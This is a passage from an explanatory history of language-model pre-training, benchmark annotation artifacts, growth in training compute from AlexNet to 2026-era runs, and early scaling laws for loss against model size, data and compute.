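2. Text of the target domain. It continues with the same exercise on the texts of the task itself, such as film reviews, without their labels.
3. The labelled task. The researchers add two new layers that output a category, and train the network on the labelled examples.

Three techniques protect what the model has already learned. Each layer's learning rate is the rate of the layer above divided by 2.6, so the lower layers, which hold more general knowledge, change least. The rates rise over the first tenth of the updates and then slowly decline. In the third stage, training starts with only the last layer and adds one more each epoch.

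ULMFiT reduced the IMDb test error to 4.6%, compared with 5.9% for the best earlier result. With only 100 labelled reviews it matched a network that had trained from scratch on ten times as many. When the second stage could also use 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched one with a hundred times as many. To measure what each stage contributed, Howard and Ruder left stages out and recorded the percentage of errors on validation data:

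| Stages used | Film reviews (25,000 labels) | Types of question (5,500 labels) | News topics (120,000 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 5.00 | 5.69 | 5.38 |
| No general text | 5.63 | 10.67 | 5.52 |
| No target-domain text | 6.99 | 6.38 | 6.09 |
| Labelled task only | 9.93 | 13.36 | 6.81 |

General text mattered most for the smallest dataset, where leaving it out nearly doubled the error. For the two larger datasets, unlabelled text from the domain itself mattered more. Peters and colleagues added a similar middle step to ELMo and found that a better fit to a task's text didn't guarantee a similar improvement on the task. One epoch of training on the text of an inference task reduced perplexity on that text from 72.1 to 16.8 but raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. Accuracy on a sentiment task hardly changed.

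Developers later trained assistants in the same order as ULMFiT's stages, from broad, plentiful data to narrow, expensive data. But ULMFiT's last stage produced a classifier for a single task, and all six of its tests were of text classification.

### Why the transformer made larger runs practical

An LSTM computes the hidden state at each token from the previous one, so a passage of 512 tokens takes 512 consecutive steps, however many processors are available. Graphics processors are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once, so an LSTM leaves much of their capacity unused.

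In 2017 Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer. It has no running summary. Each layer computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of each token with the keys of the others to decide how much of each value to use:

output for token i = Σ wᵢⱼ × valueⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (queryᵢ · keyⱼ ÷ √d)

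Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. Each token's weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1. In "The cat drank milk", the weight connecting "drank" to "cat" could be large and the weight connecting it to "The" small. After attention, a small network processes the result for each token separately.

None of these calculations needs the result from the previous position, so a graphics processor can handle every position in the passage at once, as a few large matrix multiplications. During training the complete text is available, so the model can predict token 200 from the real first 199 tokens while it also predicts token 300 from the real first 299. A mask sets the weights on later tokens to zero so that the network can't copy the answer. The layers still run in sequence, but a 12-layer model needs only 12 rounds of calculation for a 512-token passage, while an LSTM needs 512 steps.

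This advantage applies to training but not to generating text, because a transformer has to produce each token before it can compute the next. Attention also compares every pair of tokens, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the passage's length. But these comparisons connect any two tokens in one step, whereas in an LSTM information from a distant word has to pass through every update in between and can be lost along the way.

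### GPT-1 and BERT

OpenAI's GPT-1 (2018) combined the transformer with next-token pre-training and fine-tuning. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on BooksCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels. They chose books for their long continuous passages. ELMo's training text was about the same size, but its sentences were shuffled, so a model could not learn from it how a sentence depends on the ones before it.

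*Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning*, a guide to counting training data, puts BooksCorpus at about a billion words. That figure is for 11,038 books, but Radford and colleagues counted just over 7,000 unique ones, so GPT-1 may have had less text. The model went through the corpus 100 times, which makes about 130 billion training tokens if the corpus has a billion words and a token is three quarters of a word. GPT-1 has roughly 100 million parameters, so by the rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 0.9 petaflop/s-days of compute, or 170 times as much as AlexNet's.

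To fine-tune GPT-1, the researchers added one output layer and rewrote each task as a single piece of text. For natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, they joined the two sentences with a separator. For a multiple-choice question they joined the passage and question to each answer in turn and compared the scores. During fine-tuning the model also kept practising next-token prediction:

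total loss = task loss + 0.5 × next-token loss

Three epochs on the labelled data were usually enough. GPT-1 set new records on 9 of 12 datasets, often against networks designed for that one task. It chose the right ending for 86.5% of short stories, up from a previous best of 77.6%, and correctly answered 59.0% of a set of school reading questions, up from 53.3%. Copying each additional pre-trained layer improved the results, so the gain did not come from word vectors alone. GPT-1 did worse than an older LSTM on the smallest inference dataset, which had 2,490 labelled examples. It chose correctly between two possible answers 56.0% of the time, while the LSTM, which had trained on several tasks together, reached 61.7%.

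BERT followed four months later. Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google pre-trained it on BooksCorpus and the English Wikipedia, which together contain about 3.3 billion words. Like GPT-1, it needed only a small output layer and fine-tuning for each task. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks with an average score out of 100, BERT scored 80.5, compared with 72.8 for GPT-1.

BERT was up to three times as large as GPT-1 and was trained on more text, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of the masked-word exercise. The Google team therefore trained two smaller models of equal size on the same text. On the SQuAD questions, the model that predicted hidden words using the text on both sides scored 87.9, and the one that used only the text to the left scored 77.8. On sentiment classification, the scores were much closer, at 92.6 and 92.1. Using the text on both sides evidently helps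 most when a task depends on finding an exact phrase within a passage.

### GPT-2: tasks without fine-tuning

Fine-tuning had removed the need for a new network for every task, but each task still needed its own labelled dataset. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, argues that a system needs many different tasks to learn to handle tasks in general, just as a classifier needs many different images. If that takes hundreds or thousands of tasks, people would have to build as many datasets, which the paper gives as a reason to look for another method.

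OpenAI tested whether ordinary web pages contain enough examples of tasks for a language model to learn them. A page may give a French sentence followed by its English translation, or a question followed by its answer. A model must use such patterns to predict the next token well. To obtain text of reasonable quality, the researchers collected pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and other users had approved. The collection, WebText, has slightly over 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text, which *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning* converts to about 8 billion words. The largest GPT-2 model has 1.5 billion parameters.

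The researchers then tested GPT-2 on tasks written as text to continue, without training it on labelled examples or otherwise changing its parameters. For reading comprehension, the model received a passage, a conversation about it and a new question. On CoQA, a dataset of such conversations, it scored 55 F1. According to *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, this matched or beat three of four baseline systems, which had been trained on more than 127,000 labelled examples. GPT-2 also achieved the best published results on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without training on any of them.

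Other results were poor. GPT-2 correctly answered about 4% of the Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. Its translations from French into English scored 11.5 on BLEU, a scale out of 100 for overlap with human translations, while the best system trained without paired sentences scored 33.5. The researchers had tried to remove pages in other languages from the training data, and only about 10 megabytes of French remained. By 2020, the best fine-tuned system scored more than 35 points above GPT-2's 55 on CoQA, as Brown and colleagues noted in the GPT-3 paper.

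GPT-2 therefore could not replace a fine-tuned model in 2019. A comparison of four versions, from about 100 million to 1.5 billion parameters, encouraged OpenAI to continue. The larger versions did better across the tasks, and the largest could still have fitted its training text more closely.

### T5 and the C4 corpus

Google's T5 (2019) kept the fine-tuning step but used a larger model and more training data. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues gave every task, including translation, classification and summarisation, the same format. The model receives an instruction and the input as text and generates the answer as text, so all tasks use the same output layer. Pre-training used a variant of BERT's exercise in which a program removes short stretches of text and the model generates the missing pieces.

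T5 was trained on C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which was built from one month of Common Crawl. Most of that archive is menus, error messages, computer code and repeated boilerplate. The filters kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, discarded pages with placeholder text or words from a list of obscenities, and removed duplicate passages. About 750 gigabytes remained, nearly 19 times as much as WebText. The largest T5 model, with 11 billion parameters, scored 88.9 on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE on which people scored 89.8.

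The table lists the eight systems in order of publication. It gives layer sizes instead of the number of parameters where a paper describes its network that way. The last column shows the number of labelled examples for a single task.

| System | Parameters | Pre-training text | Labelled examples per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec (2013) | about 1 billion (1,000 for each of a million words) | 6 billion words of news | none for the vectors; a full dataset for any task that uses them |
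| Dai and Le (2015) | one LSTM layer of 1,024 units | up to 7.9 million film reviews | 8,500 to 560,000 |
| ELMo (2018) | 93.6 million | 30 million sentences | for example 550,000 for inference |
| ULMFiT (2018) | three LSTM layers, up to 1,150 units each | 103 million words of Wikipedia | 5,500 to 650,000, and tests with 100 |
| GPT-1 (2018) | about 100 million | about 1 billion words of novels | 2,490 to 550,000 |
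| BERT (2018) | about 300 million | 3.3 billion words of novels and Wikipedia | about 2,500 to 390,000 |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | about 8 billion words of web pages | none |
| T5 (2019) | 11 billion | 750 gigabytes of web pages | typically thousands to hundreds of thousands |

The count for ELMo comes from *Analyzing the Generalizability of Deep Contextualized Language Representations For Text Classification* (2023). Word2vec's billion parameters are misleading to compare with the other models' because they form a table, and each prediction uses only a few of its rows. A transformer uses nearly all of its parameters for every token. From GPT-1 to T5, in less than two years, the number of parameters grew about 100-fold and the amount of text about 150-fold, assuming roughly 200 million English words per gigabyte. The labelled datasets in the last column stayed about the same size throughout.

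### Accidental regularities in labelled datasets

By the end of 2019, fine-tuned models equalled or approached human scores on several benchmarks. Some researchers doubted that the scores measured the intended ability. A labelled dataset usually comes from a few hundred people who follow the same instructions, and they leave patterns in it that are unrelated to the task. Fine-tuning trains a model to use whatever patterns lower the loss on that dataset, and these unrelated ones are often the easiest to learn.

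Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) showed in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that a classifier could label many examples in SNLI without seeing the first of their two sentences. ELMo and GPT-1 both set records on this inference dataset, in which the system decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Workers had written the second sentences, and when they needed a contradiction they often used words such as "nobody" or "sleeping". A simple classifier that saw only the second sentence labelled about 67% of the examples correctly, compared with about a third for guessing. GPT-1's score of 89.9% on SNLI is therefore weaker evidence of inference than it appears.

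Niven and Kao (2019) showed that BERT relied on such patterns. When asked to pick which of two statements supports an argument, BERT was right up to 77% of the time, compared with 80% for people without training. But the word "not" and a few others appeared more often in the correct statements. When the researchers added a mirror image of every problem, so that these words appeared equally often in correct and incorrect statements, BERT's accuracy dropped to chance.

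Brown and colleagues used these findings to argue against fine-tuning in general. A larger model can represent more patterns, including accidental ones, and training on a narrow dataset does little to favour the intended pattern. A fine-tuned model may then do badly on examples from outside that dataset, and a human-level benchmark score may exaggerate its ability. The evidence that fine-tuned models do badly on unfamiliar data is mixed. One study they cite, by Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), found that larger models were not reliably better on such data, but also that pre-trained transformers lost much less accuracy on it than older networks did. Pre-training on broad text therefore reduced the problem, even when followed by fine-tuning.

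The objection is stronger against the benchmarks themselves, because if the same habits of their makers shaped both the test and the training data, the test cannot detect when a model relies on them. A model that performs a task from instructions alone never trains on the narrow dataset, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for testing GPT-3 without fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that accidental patterns running through the pre-training text as a whole can mislead such a model too.

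## 2018–2022: Measuring the growth of training compute

Most of the networks that set records between 2012 and 2019 took far more compute to train than their predecessors. *AI and Compute*, published by OpenAI in May 2018, analyzed 15 systems and found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold in about five years, from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. That is a doubling every 3.4 months, or 3.5 in the first published version. Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would have given roughly a sixfold rise over the same period.

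By 2022 other researchers had reported doubling times of six months, ten months and more than two years. They mostly agreed on how much compute each system had used, but they chose different systems and different start and end dates.

### The 15 systems

OpenAI picked results that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough published detail to estimate that compute. It left important work that used modest amounts of compute out of the trend and listed it in an appendix. That list includes the transformer paper, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero appeared four months later and used about 20,000 times as much. The trend therefore describes the largest training runs, and a line through the most influential papers would look quite different.

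OpenAI divided the history into four periods.

| Period | Hardware used for large runs | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2012 | Rarely graphics processors | very little |
| 2012–2014 | 1 to 8 graphics processors | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| 2014–2016 | 10 to 100 faster graphics processors | 0.1 to 10 |
| 2016–2017 | Hundreds or thousands of chips, some designed for neural networks | above 10 |

Between 2014 and 2016, adding chips brought diminishing returns. The usual method gives each chip a share of the batch and combines the corrections they compute. More chips require larger batches, and beyond a certain size a larger batch hardly improves the correction. In the last period, researchers found ways to train with much larger batches and took up projects that split naturally into many separate jobs.

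Google's Neural Architecture Search was a project of the second kind. A program trained 12,800 small image classifiers in order to find a good network design, using 800 graphics processors for 28 days. AlexNet had used two for about five and a half days. Comparing the two runs shows where the growth came from:

400 (number of chips) × 5.09 (running time) × 2.66 (speed of each chip) ≈ 5,400 times AlexNet's compute

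Faster chips contributed least, which fits OpenAI's view that the main causes of the growth were using more chips in parallel and a willingness to pay for them. The example also fits the definition of a training run only loosely, because OpenAI meant to count the compute for a single model and this total covers 12,800 networks. Each network took less than half as much compute as AlexNet.

Some of the other estimates are rough too. For Google's translation system, OpenAI knew the compute for a research version and multiplied it by 32 to account for the production version's larger dataset. The true factor could have been from 10 to 100. Such errors have little effect on a trend that spans 18 doublings.

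### Why AlphaGo Zero could use so much compute

AlphaGo Zero created its own training data by playing Go against itself. It started from random play, given only the rules (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017).

Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for every possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program explores continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the program has not yet tried often. At the end of each continuation, it runs the network once to judge the new position. During a three-day training run, the program explored 1,600 continuations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then chose a move according to how often the search had tried each one.

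When a game ends, every position in it becomes a training example. The loss is:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ ln pₐ + c × (sum of the squared parameters)

Here z is the result of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's estimate of it. πₐ is the share of the search that went to move a, and pₐ is the probability the network gave that move. The last term, with a small constant c, discourages overfitting. Searching usually finds better moves than the network alone, so imitating the search improves the network, which then makes the next search stronger.

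This procedure needs a great deal of arithmetic. Learning once from an image takes about three forward passes' worth, whereas a Go position costs some 1,600 forward passes before the network learns anything from it. In their largest run, which lasted 40 days, Silver and colleagues generated 29 million games and made 3.1 million updates on batches of 2,048 positions. If a game averaged 200 moves and the search was as large as in the three-day run, the totals were:

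playing: 29 million × 200 × 1,600 ≈ 9.3 × 10^12 forward passes

learning: 3.1 million × 2,048 × 3 ≈ 1.9 × 10^10 forward passes

On these assumptions, playing took about 500 times as much arithmetic as learning. The playing was also easy to spread over many chips, because the games do not depend on each other. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero, the successor program, used 5,000 of Google's TPUs (chips designed for neural networks) to play games and only 64 newer ones to train the network.

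The extra computation produced a stronger player. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, an earlier program that had learned partly from human games and had beaten leading professionals 60–0. But few tasks outside games have both exact rules that a computer can simulate millions of times and an indisputable result. In 2018 most other projects had no comparable way to turn compute into training data, so AlphaGo Zero was a poor guide to how much compute they would use next.

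### How long could companies afford the trend?

OpenAI expected that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and physics would limit their efficiency. But the largest runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. So OpenAI concluded that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon.

Two months later Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated when the money would run out. Compute was growing tenfold about every year, while the price of a given amount of computation fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest project would therefore rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary experiments, and asked how long it would take to reach two ceilings:

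- A large technology company might spend $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. Costs would reach that level in 3.7 to 4.6 years.
- The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of national income, as it had on the Manhattan Project. That would take 4.9 to 6 years.

These periods are 7 to 9% too long because a calculation in Carey's footnotes mistakes 0.97 years per tenfold increase for 0.97 tenfold increases per year. Correcting the error hardly changes the conclusion. Even if special chips made computation a thousand times cheaper, they would extend the trend by only three or four years, so Carey estimated that it could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years.

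Carey also compared the trend with estimates of the computation in a human brain. The median of the estimates he used was 10^18 operations per second, enough to simulate the electrical activity of individual neurons. Running such a simulation for 18 years, the length of a childhood, would take:

10^18 FLOP/s × 18 years ≈ 6.6 million petaflop/s-days

AlphaGo Zero had used about 1,860, so at the rate of 2018 the largest runs would pass this milestone within 3.5 years. Carey's next milestone accounted for programs learning more slowly than people. AlphaGo Zero had needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman, which would take a person nearly 300 years at one game an hour. The largest runs would have enough compute to simulate a brain for that long 14 months after the first milestone. Simulating the evolution of nervous systems lay many decades beyond any affordable run.

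The dates depend almost entirely on which estimate of the brain's computation one accepts. The lowest puts a simulated childhood at 200 petaflop/s-days, which AlphaGo Zero had already exceeded. The highest, which includes the chemistry of every cell, puts it at 7 × 10^13 petaflop/s-days. *On AI and Compute* (2019), a reply to Carey, argues for the lower estimates because simulating a brain in physical detail probably takes far more computation than matching what it can do.

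### A pessimistic reading

Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, argued that OpenAI's figures suggested powerful AI was further away than people had thought, whereas many others took them as a sign that it was closer. Observers in 2018 already knew roughly what AI systems could do. If compute had grown faster than they realised, each increase must have produced less progress than they realised, and the growth must also be nearer its limits. Garfinkel pointed out that people in other fields treat fast-growing research inputs as a bad sign. Drug companies, for example, have spent exponentially more on research without developing new drugs any faster.

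The 2019 reply expresses the disagreement as a simple formula:

capability = compute × quality of algorithms

If compute is higher than people believed, they must either lower their opinion of the algorithms or raise their opinion of what the systems can do. Garfinkel's conclusion holds only if people could already judge capability fairly accurately. According to the reply, lowering one's opinion of the algorithms is probably the natural choice, but there is room to raise the estimate of capability too.

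Garfinkel's objection to treating the growth rate alone as good news is sound. Settling the question requires measuring how much performance improves as compute rises, and *AI and Compute* contained no such measurements. Garfinkel also noted that its figures cover only the best-funded projects, so they are a poor guide to progress if progress depends on the compute available to a typical talented researcher.

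### GPT-3 and the end of the 3.4-month doubling

According to Sevilla and colleagues, Lyzhov (2021) added seven newer systems to OpenAI's data and concluded that growth had stalled soon after *AI and Compute* appeared. Lyzhov estimated that GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, while Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero makes the ratio about two. Both ratios are far below the 550-fold growth that doubling every 3.4 months would have produced in the 31 months between the AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 papers.

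Over the whole period from AlexNet, the slowdown is less visible. The average doubling time was 4.6 months if AlexNet's paper marks the start. Starting instead from the ImageNet competition in September 2012 makes the period 92 months:

92 months ÷ log₂(3,640 ÷ 0.0054) = 92 ÷ 19.36 ≈ 4.8 months

If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, GPT-3 would have used 2^(92 ÷ 3.4), or about 140 million, times as much as AlexNet. It actually used about 670,000 times as much, so it fell short of the trend by a factor of roughly 200. (With the later starting date, the factor is about 110.)

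The growth behind this average slowed sharply after AlphaGo Zero. More than 18 of the 19 doublings came in the five years before it, and only about one in the two and a half years after. Sevilla and colleagues quote an estimate that training GPT-3 cost $4.6 million. At the same price per operation, a run on the old trend would have cost nearly a billion dollars. Companies therefore left the trend long before costs reached the $20 billion that Carey had described as an upper limit.

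### How the choice of systems changes the doubling time

Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022. They found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010, close to Moore's law, and about every six months afterwards. The next table shows how much the doubling time depends on the period and the systems included.

| Systems and period | Number | Doubling time in months (95% interval) |
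|---|---|---|
| All, September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 (2.8–6.2) |
| All, December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 (3.3–7.1) |
| All, September 2012 to February 2022 | 93 | 5.7 (4.9–6.8) |
| Large-scale only, September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 (7.7–17.1) |

For the period OpenAI studied, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time close to OpenAI's 3.4 months, using twice as many systems.

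The doubling time for the whole period is longer than for either half because the lines fitted to the two halves do not meet. In December 2017, the first line reaches 10^21 FLOP, but the second starts at 5 × 10^19, 20 times lower. Several of the last systems in the first half were AlphaGo programs with exceptionally large runs, which pulled the end of the first line upwards. The second line starts low because the second half contains many smaller systems. Estimated growth is therefore very fast if the data stop at the end of 2017, and almost zero if they start then with only the largest system.

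Sevilla and colleagues prefer to separate two trends. Training compute for most systems kept doubling about every six months. From late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, a few large companies also paid for much bigger runs, whose compute doubled more slowly, about every ten months. On this reading, OpenAI's estimate was too steep because it was based on one line through both groups, and Lyzhov's was too flat because it was based only on the top of the larger group.

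The evidence for a separate group is thin. It rests on 16 systems, which the researchers picked out by eye before finding a statistical threshold that would select them. A lower threshold changes the doubling time only a little, to 11.6 months, but the researchers say they are not confident in the distinction. They also thought the slower growth among the largest systems might be noise, or might reflect the chip shortage of 2020–2022, the difficulty of building very large clusters, limited budgets or unpublished models.

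Later data are evidence against a lasting slowdown in the growth of the largest training runs. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists the training compute of Google's PaLM as 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, eight times that of GPT-3. PaLM came out 23 months after GPT-3, which implies a doubling every 7.7 months. By 2024, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* reported that training compute was growing by a factor of four to five a year for both notable models and frontier models, compared with the factor of 2.3 that a ten-month doubling would give.

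### The falling compute needed for a fixed result

As training compute grew, researchers also learned to use it more efficiently. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured this in *AI and Efficiency* (2020). They trained many later network designs, mostly from public code, and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet.

By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. A machine running at one petaflop/s would have taken about eight minutes to train AlexNet, but could train the newer network to the same accuracy in 11 seconds. Moore's law would have reduced the cost only 11-fold over the same years.

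The compute needed to match other results fell even faster. The transformer beat an earlier translation network with 61 times less compute after three years, and AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level with an estimated eight times less after one year. These are only a few measurements on a few tasks, and OpenAI expected similar rates mainly in tasks with comparable progress and investment. The method also leaves out the value of a new ability when it first appears, because it measures gains only after some network can do the task.

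Hernandez and Brown observed that gains in hardware and algorithms multiply, which affects Garfinkel's argument in two ways. If better algorithms also contributed to the progress between 2012 and 2018, the total input behind that progress was larger than OpenAI's compute figures alone, and the return on it was lower. But progress could continue for some time after spending stopped growing, because the same money would train a better network each year.

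Efficiency is harder to measure for language models. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had the same effect as doubling compute every 5 to 14 months, or multiplying it by 1.8 to 5.3 a year. Combined with compute growth of four to five times a year, the overall improvement could have been between 7-fold and 26-fold a year. Over three years, the higher rate produces about 50 times as much improvement as the lower one, so uncertainty about algorithms is a much larger problem for forecasts than the remaining uncertainty about compute.

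### Compute growth by 2026

Training compute has kept doubling about every six months. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, updated in September 2025, puts its growth for notable models since 2010 at 4.4 times a year, a doubling every 5.6 months. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put the growth for frontier language models since 2020 at 5 times a year, a doubling every 5.2 months.

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its main findings. Its training took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 1,600 times as much as GPT-3 and a billion times as much as AlexNet. That is 5.8 million petaflop/s-days, slightly below Carey's median figure for simulating a brain through childhood. Had the 2018 trend continued, training runs would have reached this level around the beginning of 2021. Larger unpublished runs may exist.

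Cost is one limit on further growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows by a factor of 3.5 each year, and that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Together, these would multiply compute by 5.2 each year, which is close to the measured growth. Most of the growth therefore still comes from spending, as it did when OpenAI examined it in 2018. In its 2024 edition, Epoch AI estimated that cost was growing by a factor of only two to three each year.

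Developers can also train models for longer. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, frontier training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 each year and could last a full year by about 2029, with an uncertainty range of 2026 to 2036. Much longer runs look unattractive because a competitor who started later with better chips could overtake them. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5.

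The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the compute used in the largest run grows fivefold a year, the share of new chips that run needs doubles every year.

Data centres impose a similar limit. The largest that Epoch AI knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. Running the whole site for 100 days at 40% utilisation would provide:

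1.5 million × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 5.2 × 10^27 FLOP

That is ten times Grok 4's training compute. If training compute grew 5 times a year from Grok 4, a run in November 2026 would need about 4.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which would occupy most of the world's largest site for about three months. Meta's planned Hyperion site should have about 2.5 times the capacity of Colossus 2 by January 2028, but keeping to the trend would require a more than sixfold increase by then. Developers can train one model across several sites, as they did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5, though each site needs its own power supply. The largest sites are approaching one gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and take around two years to build.

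Epoch AI expects the growth of compute, costs and data centres to continue through 2030, but another of its analyses describes how growth could slow earlier for the leading laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to expand their compute faster than the world's total supply has grown because other companies still hold much of it. Within a few years the leaders may hold a much larger share, and their growth would then depend more directly on how fast the industry can produce chips and build data centres. The industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks speeding up production from that level would require dramatic economic changes.

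## 2017–2022: Formulas linking loss to model size, data and compute

In December 2017, researchers at the Chinese internet company Baidu published measurements of how much neural networks improve with more training data. By 2022, researchers had turned such measurements into formulas that developers could use to choose a model's size and the amount of training text before paying for the run. The two most influential formulas for language models, from OpenAI in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022, led to different choices for the same amount of compute.

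### Error as a power of dataset size

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks to translate, predict text, classify images and recognise speech. They divided each dataset into subsets, each about twice as large as the one before, and searched for the network size that worked best on each. The experiments took about 50 years of graphics-processor time. Once a subset was large enough to learn from, the error followed a power law:

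error = k × (amount of data)^−α

Increasing the data tenfold multiplies the error by 10^−α. If the exponent α is 0.1, this factor is 0.79, so the error falls by 21%. If α is 0.05, the error falls by 11%. Each further tenfold increase removes the same percentage of the remaining error. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, so researchers can extend the line to sizes they have not tried.

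| Task and measure of error | Exponent | Effect of 10 times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, top-1 error | 0.309 | 51% lower | 9 times |
| Speech recognition, wrong characters | 0.299 | 50% lower | 10 times |
| Translation, wrong tokens | 0.128 | 26% lower | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character, loss | 0.094 | 19% lower | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word, loss | 0.066 | 14% lower | 39,000 times |

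Theoretical work had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1. With an exponent of 0.5, four times as much data would halve the error. The measured exponents were all smaller, and those for language were the smallest, so language models would need enormous amounts of text to improve much.

Better network designs did not change the exponent. Two quite different recurrent networks had almost the same exponent for predicting words, and doubling the number of layers in one of them moved its line slightly without changing the slope. Hestness and colleagues concluded that researchers could compare designs on small datasets and expect the ranking to hold on large ones.

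The straight line holds only over a middle range of dataset sizes. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the image classifiers did no better than guessing. Even with unlimited data, the error would not reach zero, because some labels are wrong and some questions have no certain answer. None of the real tasks came close to this minimum error.

Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, put the size of the network and the size of the dataset into one formula:

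error = a/n^α + b/m^β + c

Here n is the number of training examples (images or words), m is the number of parameters, and c is the floor. If the dataset is small, the first term is large and a bigger network cannot reduce it. The researchers tested the formula on six image datasets and three text datasets, adding a factor for networks so small that they only guess. For ImageNet and a collection of Wikipedia articles, they fitted it to networks with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data. The fitted formula then predicted the errors of the larger networks with an average deviation below 5%.

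### OpenAI's three laws

In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published measurements for transformers that predict text. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web pages. These parameter counts exclude the embedding table, which holds the list of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary. The results formed a cleaner line without those parameters.

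The shape of a network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and about as many parameters. The number of parameters, the amount of text and the compute did matter, and each followed a power law as long as the other two were not the bottleneck:

| What limits the model | Loss | Effect of 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10^13 ÷ N)^0.076 | 16% lower |
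| Tokens of text, D | (5.4 × 10^13 ÷ D)^0.095 | 20% lower |
| Compute, C, in petaflop/s-days, divided in the best way | (3.1 × 10^8 ÷ C)^0.050 | 11% lower |

According to the first law, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and unlimited text would reach a loss of 2.30, and one with 15 billion would reach 1.93.

For a developer with a fixed amount of compute, the important question was how to divide it. Since training compute is about six times parameters times tokens, a larger model has to train on less text. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models learned more from each token, and that the best size grew quickly with the budget:

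best N ∝ C^0.73, best D ∝ C^0.27

With ten times the compute, a model should therefore be 5.4 times as large but trained on only 1.9 times as much text. Training should also stop early, when the loss is still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. Researchers usually continued until it was within about 2%. By the formulas, stopping early with a model 2.7 times as large reaches the same loss with 65% less compute. The paper's discussion suggests that "big models may be more important than big data."

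Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that their laws could not hold forever. If training data grows as slowly with compute (C) as they advised, the data law implies that loss can fall only as C^−0.03, while the compute law predicts that it falls as C^−0.05. The two predictions meet at about 10^4 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, though these values could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Kaplan and colleagues described that point as many orders of magnitude away, but GPT-3, four months later, used more than a third of that much compute.

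Developers followed the advice. Most of the large models of the next two years trained on about as much text as GPT-3, however big they were:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 (2021) | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2022) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
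| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

### DeepMind's three estimates

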